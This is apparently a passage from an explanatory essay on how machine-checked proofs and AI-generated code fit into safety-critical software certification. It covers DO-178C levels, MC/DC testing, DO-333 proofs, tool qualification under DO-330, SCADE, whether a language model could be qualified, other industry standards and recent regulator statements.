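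The usual reply is that a machine can check each step more reliably than a reader can, and recent experience strongly supports this. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge released an AI-written proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a famous open problem in mathematics, in 17 million lines of Lean. Reading it at one line a second, eight hours a day, would take about 590 days. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) certified it the next day. By then, experts had vetted the short statement of the hypothesis, dozens of people had compiled the proof, two tools had confirmed that it proved that statement, and several kernels had accepted it. Sutherland (2026), in *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis*, also found that it depended only on Lean's three standard axioms.

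A social process did take place here, but it concerned the statement and the checkers. De Millo and colleagues did not foresee that people could do this work once for thousands of proofs instead of repeating it for each one. Someone still has to do it, and Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) points out that nobody had yet systematically run the necessary tests on many AI-generated proofs, including those in a collection of 722 papers that OpenAI released in October. Benjamin Friedman, a mathematician, accepts results checked in Lean but calls this "basically an appeal to authority" in Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026). Relying on authority is a loss for someone who wants to understand a theorem, but it changes little for an airline passenger, who has never read the flight software either.

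Their objection holds up better when it concerns what people learn from reading a proof beyond whether its steps are valid. Someone who read the proof about the Raft-like protocol would have noticed that it succeeded only because no machine could ever become a candidate. Checks for contradictory assumptions replace part of this reading, but they cover only problems that somebody has thought of. The point about specifications also holds for new applications, though much less for ciphers and file formats.

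James Fetzer objected in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988) that a proof concerns an abstract object, while a running program is a physical process. Logic can establish what an ideal machine would do, but only experience can show that a real machine behaves like the ideal one. Ten computer scientists, including Nancy Leveson, protested in a letter that Fetzer was attacking a claim people in the field did not make. Others replied that the calculations for a bridge have the same limitation, and nobody considers them useless.

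Fetzer was right that a proof cannot guarantee how a physical machine will behave, and his argument holds whether or not a person reads the proof. In the cases of the PowerPC instruction, the overflow beneath lean-zip and the heated memory chips, the real machine behaved differently from the one described in the proof. But Fetzer treated this gap as fixed, and it has become much narrower. Proofs that once stopped at the source code now extend to machine instructions and, for Lee and Kang's multiprocessor, to the design of the processor. Only tests on the physical machine can cover the remaining gap.

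## What do certification rules ask of generated code and of the tools that write it?

Certification rules allow machine-written code in critical systems, even code from a language model, if somebody verifies it as thoroughly as hand-written code. A company may skip part of that verification only if it has shown that the tool that wrote the code is dependable. Suppliers of deterministic generators have done this, and Airbus has used such a tool for flight controls, but a language model could not meet the same requirements.

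### How aviation approves software

Regulators approve nearly all software on commercial aircraft under DO-178C, a standard that two industry bodies, RTCA in the United States and EUROCAE in Europe, completed in 2011. The FAA's *Airborne Software Development Assurance Using EUROCAE ED-12( ) and RTCA DO-178( )* (2017) accepts it as one way to comply with the safety regulations. A company may propose another way, but if it chooses DO-178C, it has to follow the whole standard.

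A safety assessment of the aircraft first identifies the worst effect a fault in each program could have. The severity of that effect sets the program's level, which determines how many objectives the company has to meet. One objective is that the source code follows the project's coding rules.

| Level | Worst effect of a failure | Objectives | Objectives needing an independent check | Code the tests must cover |
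|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Deaths, usually with loss of the aircraft | 71 | 30 | Every condition in every decision (MC/DC) |
| B | Serious or fatal injuries | 69 | 18 | Every decision, both ways |
| C | Discomfort or minor injuries, or much more work for the crew | 62 | 5 | Every statement |
| D | Inconvenience | 26 | 2 | No requirement |
| E | None | 0 | 0 | No requirement |

Level A has only two more objectives than level B, but it requires more independent checking and stricter tests. At level D, the source code is not part of the design data for the certified product. At every level, the evidence is about how carefully the team built and checked the program. No level corresponds to a measured failure rate, because testing cannot establish rates as low as one in a billion.

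Much of that evidence comes from tracing. For example, an airliner's spoilers are wing panels that rise after landing to help it brake. A simplified requirement might be that they rise when the pilot has armed them and at least one of the two main landing gears carries weight. Engineers break this into low-level requirements detailed enough to program from. They then link each one to the code that implements it, the tests that check it and the results of those tests.

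The links have to work in both directions, so that a reviewer can follow them down from the requirements to find any that nobody implemented or tested, and up from the code to find code that no requirement calls for. At level A, the team also has to verify any machine instructions added by the compiler that do not correspond to anything in the source.

### MC/DC in a small example

MC/DC stands for modified condition/decision coverage. The tests must show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The decision for the spoilers is

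A and (B or C)

where A means that the pilot has armed them, B that the left gear carries weight and C that the right gear does. Four tests are enough:

| Test | A | B | C | Spoilers open? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | true | true | false | yes |
| 2 | false | true | false | no |
| 3 | true | false | false | no |
| 4 | true | false | true | yes |

Tests 1 and 2 differ only in A, and the outcome changes. The outcome also changes between tests 1 and 3, which differ only in B, and between tests 3 and 4, which differ only in C. Trying every combination would take eight tests instead of four. The difference grows with the number of conditions. A decision with ten conditions needs at least 11 tests for MC/DC but has 1,024 combinations.

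Tests 1 and 2 alone produce both a true and a false decision, which is enough for level B. If the programmer forgot the right gear and wrote "A and B", both tests would still pass, but test 4 would fail because the spoilers would stay closed with the right gear on the ground.

Teams have to derive their tests from the requirements and only then measure which code the tests covered. This helps them find the opposite mistake, an extra condition in the code. If the requirement mentions only the left gear, a tester has no reason to vary C, and the measurement will show that no test exercised C's effect. Someone then has to find out whether a test or requirement is missing, or whether the condition should not be there. A secret password in a login program would leave the same kind of gap in coverage, even if the program had been proved to meet a weak specification.

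MC/DC is still a weak check on arithmetic. Every decision in binary search has a single condition, so tests that run every branch also achieve MC/DC, but they can miss the overflow. DO-178C separately requires reviewers to look for overflow and testers to try abnormal inputs, but both depend on somebody thinking of a very large array.

### What DO-333 lets a proof replace

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, lets a company use proofs in place of many reviews and many tests of code against low-level requirements. If a proof shows that the spoiler function returns true exactly when A and (B or C) holds, it covers all eight combinations of A, B and C, so the four tests become unnecessary. Airbus had already replaced unit tests with proofs for part of the A380's software under the previous edition of the standard.

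The company has to show that its method is sound and justify every assumption. If it proves a property of the source code, it also has to show that the property still holds after compilation. Some tests of the compiled program on the real hardware are still required.

Coverage measurements need a substitute too, because a proof doesn't run the code. The team has to show that the proofs cover each requirement completely, that the set of requirements is complete, and that the program contains no unintended code or data flows. Showing that the set of requirements is complete is the hardest.

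### When a tool needs qualification

Rapita Systems explains that a tool needs qualification if a team uses it to meet an objective and does not verify its output by other means. Compilers usually do not need qualification, because the team tests the compiled program.

DO-330, a companion standard, sets out what qualification involves. According to Pothon (2013), in *DO-330/ED-215*, the committee wanted to encourage the use of tools, provided they were at least as dependable as the manual work they replaced. There are five tool qualification levels (TQLs), and TQL-1 is the strictest:

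| What the tool does | Level A | Level B | Level C | Level D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writes part of the aircraft's software, so could insert an error | TQL-1 | TQL-2 | TQL-3 | TQL-4 |
| Checks something, and its result also justifies dropping other checks | TQL-4 | TQL-4 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |
| Only checks something, so could miss an error | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 | TQL-5 |

Suppose a company uses a verifier to prove that a level A program never divides by zero. If the company claims only that result, TQL-5 is enough. If it also uses the proof to justify leaving out other checks, the verifier needs TQL-4. According to Pothon, the second case is stricter because the standard relies on several filters to catch errors, and the company is removing one. A company that lacks the evidence for TQL-4 can still qualify the verifier at TQL-5 and keep the other checks.

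At TQL-5, the user mainly has to state what the tool must do and show that it does so on the computers the team will use. TQL-1 requires a development process much like that for level A software. The tool's developer has to describe every function, including how the tool responds to failures, and test the tool against that description. The tests must also exercise the outside components the tool depends on, such as file and memory routines. The user then has to validate the tool for the project, because qualification applies only in a particular context.

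### SCADE

SCADE is a commercial tool for designing control software. Its language descends from Lustre, and its code generator, KCG, is qualified at the strictest level. Airbus used it for flight-control software on the A380. For the spoiler function, the work would go like this:

1. Engineers write the requirement in words.
2. They draw a diagram in which B and C enter an "or" block, and its result enters an "and" block with A. Reviewers compare the diagram with the requirement.
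3. KCG translates the diagram into C.
4. An ordinary compiler turns the C into machine code, which the team tests on the aircraft's computer.

With an unqualified generator, someone would have to compare the C code with the diagram, which serves as the low-level requirements, and test the code against it. KCG's qualification removes most of that work, both for the first version and each time the team changes the diagram and regenerates the code.

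Qualification is feasible because the language is so restricted. A program uses a fixed amount of memory, contains no loops of unknown length and calculates its outputs once per cycle. The generator's developers can therefore list every kind of block and specify its translation. The qualification does not cover the diagram, so if an engineer drew an "and" block instead of an "or", the mistake would reach the aircraft unless a reviewer or a test caught it. It does not cover the compiler either. Teams deal with that partly by compiling and testing samples of the C constructs that KCG can produce.

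### Could a language model be qualified?

A language model accepts any text as input, so nobody can list its functions and specify the right output for each. The requirement "write correct code" is too vague for a tester to derive expected results from. Measuring coverage of the tool's own code would also reveal very little, because the program that runs a neural network performs the same multiplications for every request, and a single prompt could exercise almost all of it. The model's output depends on billions of learned numbers, which don't trace to any requirements.

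Randomness in a model's output is a smaller obstacle to qualification. DO-178B, the previous edition, allowed qualification only for tools that give the same output for the same input in the same environment. An engineer could meet this requirement by keeping the model, its settings and the computer it runs on unchanged. But the output could still change completely if somebody reworded the request, and each new version of the model would need new qualification evidence.

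The remaining route is to leave the model unqualified and verify what it writes. EASA (2026), the EU's aviation regulator, told a conference of aviation authorities in September that AI tools "may not require qualification" if somebody fully and independently verifies their output. If people rely on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the tool needs qualification to a level that matches the risk. The statement covers AI tools in general and does not mention code, but it follows the same principle as DO-330.

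A team can treat an AI model as another programmer and carry out every DO-178C check on its code. This saves only the work of writing the code, which for level A software usually costs less than verifying it. Alternatively, the model can draw the SCADE diagram, which people review before KCG generates the code.

Alternatively, the model can write both the code and its proof, and the company can qualify the verifier, which is an ordinary program with a precisely defined task. AdaCore's *AI Code Generation for Safety-Critical Software*, published in November 2026, describes a product that combines AI-written code with proofs in SPARK. AdaCore sells both the product and the verifier. Tests against real software would still be necessary, as Philipp's work in SPARK showed.

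Letting the model write the tests raises the same question. Pothon gives the example of a tool that turns test cases into detailed test procedures. If the tool is qualified at TQL-5, the team need not separately check that the procedures are correct. TQL-5 is much less demanding than TQL-1, but the user still has to define what the tool must do and show that it does so. Having people review a language model's tests is probably simpler than qualifying the model.

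### Cars, industry, medicine and security

Other industries use the same basic approach but treat proof differently:

| Standard | Used for | Position on proof |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Cars | Recommended at the two highest of four levels |
| IEC 61508 | Industrial equipment | Recommended at the middle levels, highly recommended at the highest |
| IEC 62304 | Medical devices | Neither required nor excluded |
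| Common Criteria | Security products | Required for the design at the highest level |

Under ISO 26262, the confidence required in a tool depends on whether an error in the tool could affect safety and how likely the team is to notice it. If later checks would very probably expose the error, the tool needs no qualification. A language model whose code goes through full verification could be exempt on this basis, but a company would have to show that its checks catch the kinds of errors that language models make.

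In IEC 61508, "highly recommended" means that a company has to justify leaving a technique out. The standard also calls for evidence about compilers and other tools whose output ends up in the running program. A proof can contribute to that evidence. For example, the engine maker MTU Friedrichshafen qualified the formally verified compiler CompCert for the controls of emergency generators in nuclear power plants.

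IEC 62304 mainly regulates process. It calls for plans, requirements, risk management and verification records, and more detailed design work for software that could kill or seriously injure someone. But it sets no coverage criterion like MC/DC, and the manufacturer largely decides what counts as passing.

Common Criteria is the only one of the four that can require a proof. It has seven assurance levels, and the customer or government buying the product usually decides which one the product must meet. At level 7, the highest, the developer must write formal descriptions of the product's security functions and design, and prove that they agree. The proof doesn't have to cover the source code, although seL4's does, and evaluators rely on tests and inspection for whatever the proof leaves out.

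### What regulators have said since 2025

Regulators have written far more about AI that runs inside a product than about AI that writes ordinary code. EASA proposed its first detailed rules on AI in November 2025. Avionics and Testing Innovations' *EASA’s first regulatory proposal on Artificial Intelligence for Aviation is now open* reports that these rules cover systems that learn from data and that EASA intends to add generative AI later. In June, EASA (2026) released draft guidance that also covers reinforcement learning, symbolic AI and more autonomous operation.

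ED-324/ARP6983, an industry standard for machine learning in aircraft, is also about components that run in the aircraft. SAE International and EUROCAE (2025), who are writing it, explain that existing standards assume a design people can understand and code they can trace to requirements, neither of which a neural network offers. A language model, however, produces ordinary source code that a reviewer can read, trace and test, regardless of how the model produced it.

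The closest thing to a rule for such tools is ISO 22440, which is still a draft. It has an appendix on classifying and qualifying AI tools, according to *AI-based Tooling* (2026) from ELISA, a project on using Linux in safety-critical systems. ED-324/ARP6983 is due to be published at the end of 2026, according to ELISA's slides from June.

The FAA planned a policy statement for late 2024 that would have covered tools indirectly. Unmanned Airspace reports that the agency planned to ask applicants to disclose any use of AI in their systems or in preparing documents, and to discuss the certification path early. The FAA's *Use of Generative AI Tools and Services* (2025) governs the agency's own employees and contractors and is not a rule on generated code.

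The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) published draft guidance in January 2025 on AI functions inside medical devices, such as a model that reads scans. The guidance sets no separate requirements for ordinary device code that a model wrote. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, holds the manufacturer responsible for a product's security whoever or whatever wrote the code. The manufacturer has to assess the risks, sell the product without known exploitable vulnerabilities and fix those that appear later. Most of these duties apply from December 2027, and none of them requires a proof or a qualified code generator.

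No certified safety-critical system is publicly known to contain code from a language model. Some may exist, since manufacturers rarely publish how they wrote their software and a programmer could use a model without telling the certification team. Aircraft have flown with code from deterministic generators for decades.

### Do process rules keep out safer code?

Critics of process-based rules can point out that the evidence is often indirect. DO-178C does not explain why meeting its objectives should make a program safe, and a program that meets them can still contain a serious bug. A program with a machine-checked proof of a strong theorem might be refused approval because nobody kept the required records while writing it. This could happen to OSS-Verify's patched libraries.

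The rules also make approved code harder to improve. If an agent finds an overflow in an approved program and supplies a repair with a proof, the FAA still requires an analysis of what the change affects and how much verification to repeat, so a known bug may stay in service for longer. The rules favor companies with established methods, too. These companies may keep using processes from the previous edition of the standard, but only with formal methods that the FAA accepted on an earlier project.

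The defence is that a proof rarely covers everything a change can affect. The repaired function might return the right answer but take longer, causing the flight computer to miss a deadline. Version records also matter, because somebody has to make sure that the aircraft gets the verified version and not an outdated one or one with a back door like that in xz-utils.

However, a certification process can fail even at safety assessment, which is one of its strengths. The assessment decides how strict all the later checks are, so a mistake there weakens the whole process. On the Boeing 737 MAX, software that pushed the nose down relied on a single sensor at a time, and Boeing's safety assessment rated its unwanted activation below catastrophic. Two crashes in 2018 and 2019 killed 346 people. The software did what its requirements specified, so a proof of the code would not have corrected the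 mistake in the assessment.

DO-178C achieves independence by having someone other than the author check the work. It was not written for a language model that produces the requirements, code and tests in separate sessions. Those sessions may share a misunderstanding, as programs from different models did in the experiment with missile-interception software. A company that can generate code cheaply may be tempted to automate the checking with the same model, and its records could then look complete even though the checks had lost much of their value.

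The FAA and NASA are considering the Overarching Properties as a basis for approving software that existing standards do not suit. This proposal would judge the product more directly, replacing the long list of objectives with three claims: that the defined behaviour is what people wanted (intent), that the product behaves as defined (correctness), and that anything extra in it does no unacceptable harm (innocuity). In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System*, Paul, Prince and colleagues (2026) applied these properties to a hypothetical neural network that steers an aircraft along the runway after touchdown.

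The same three claims would suit machine-written code. A proof could support correctness directly, whether a person or a machine wrote the program, but reviews and realistic tests would still have to support intent. The innocuity claim would cover the secret password that a weak specification permits. Paul and colleagues say their approach needs further work, and the FAA has not adopted it as policy.
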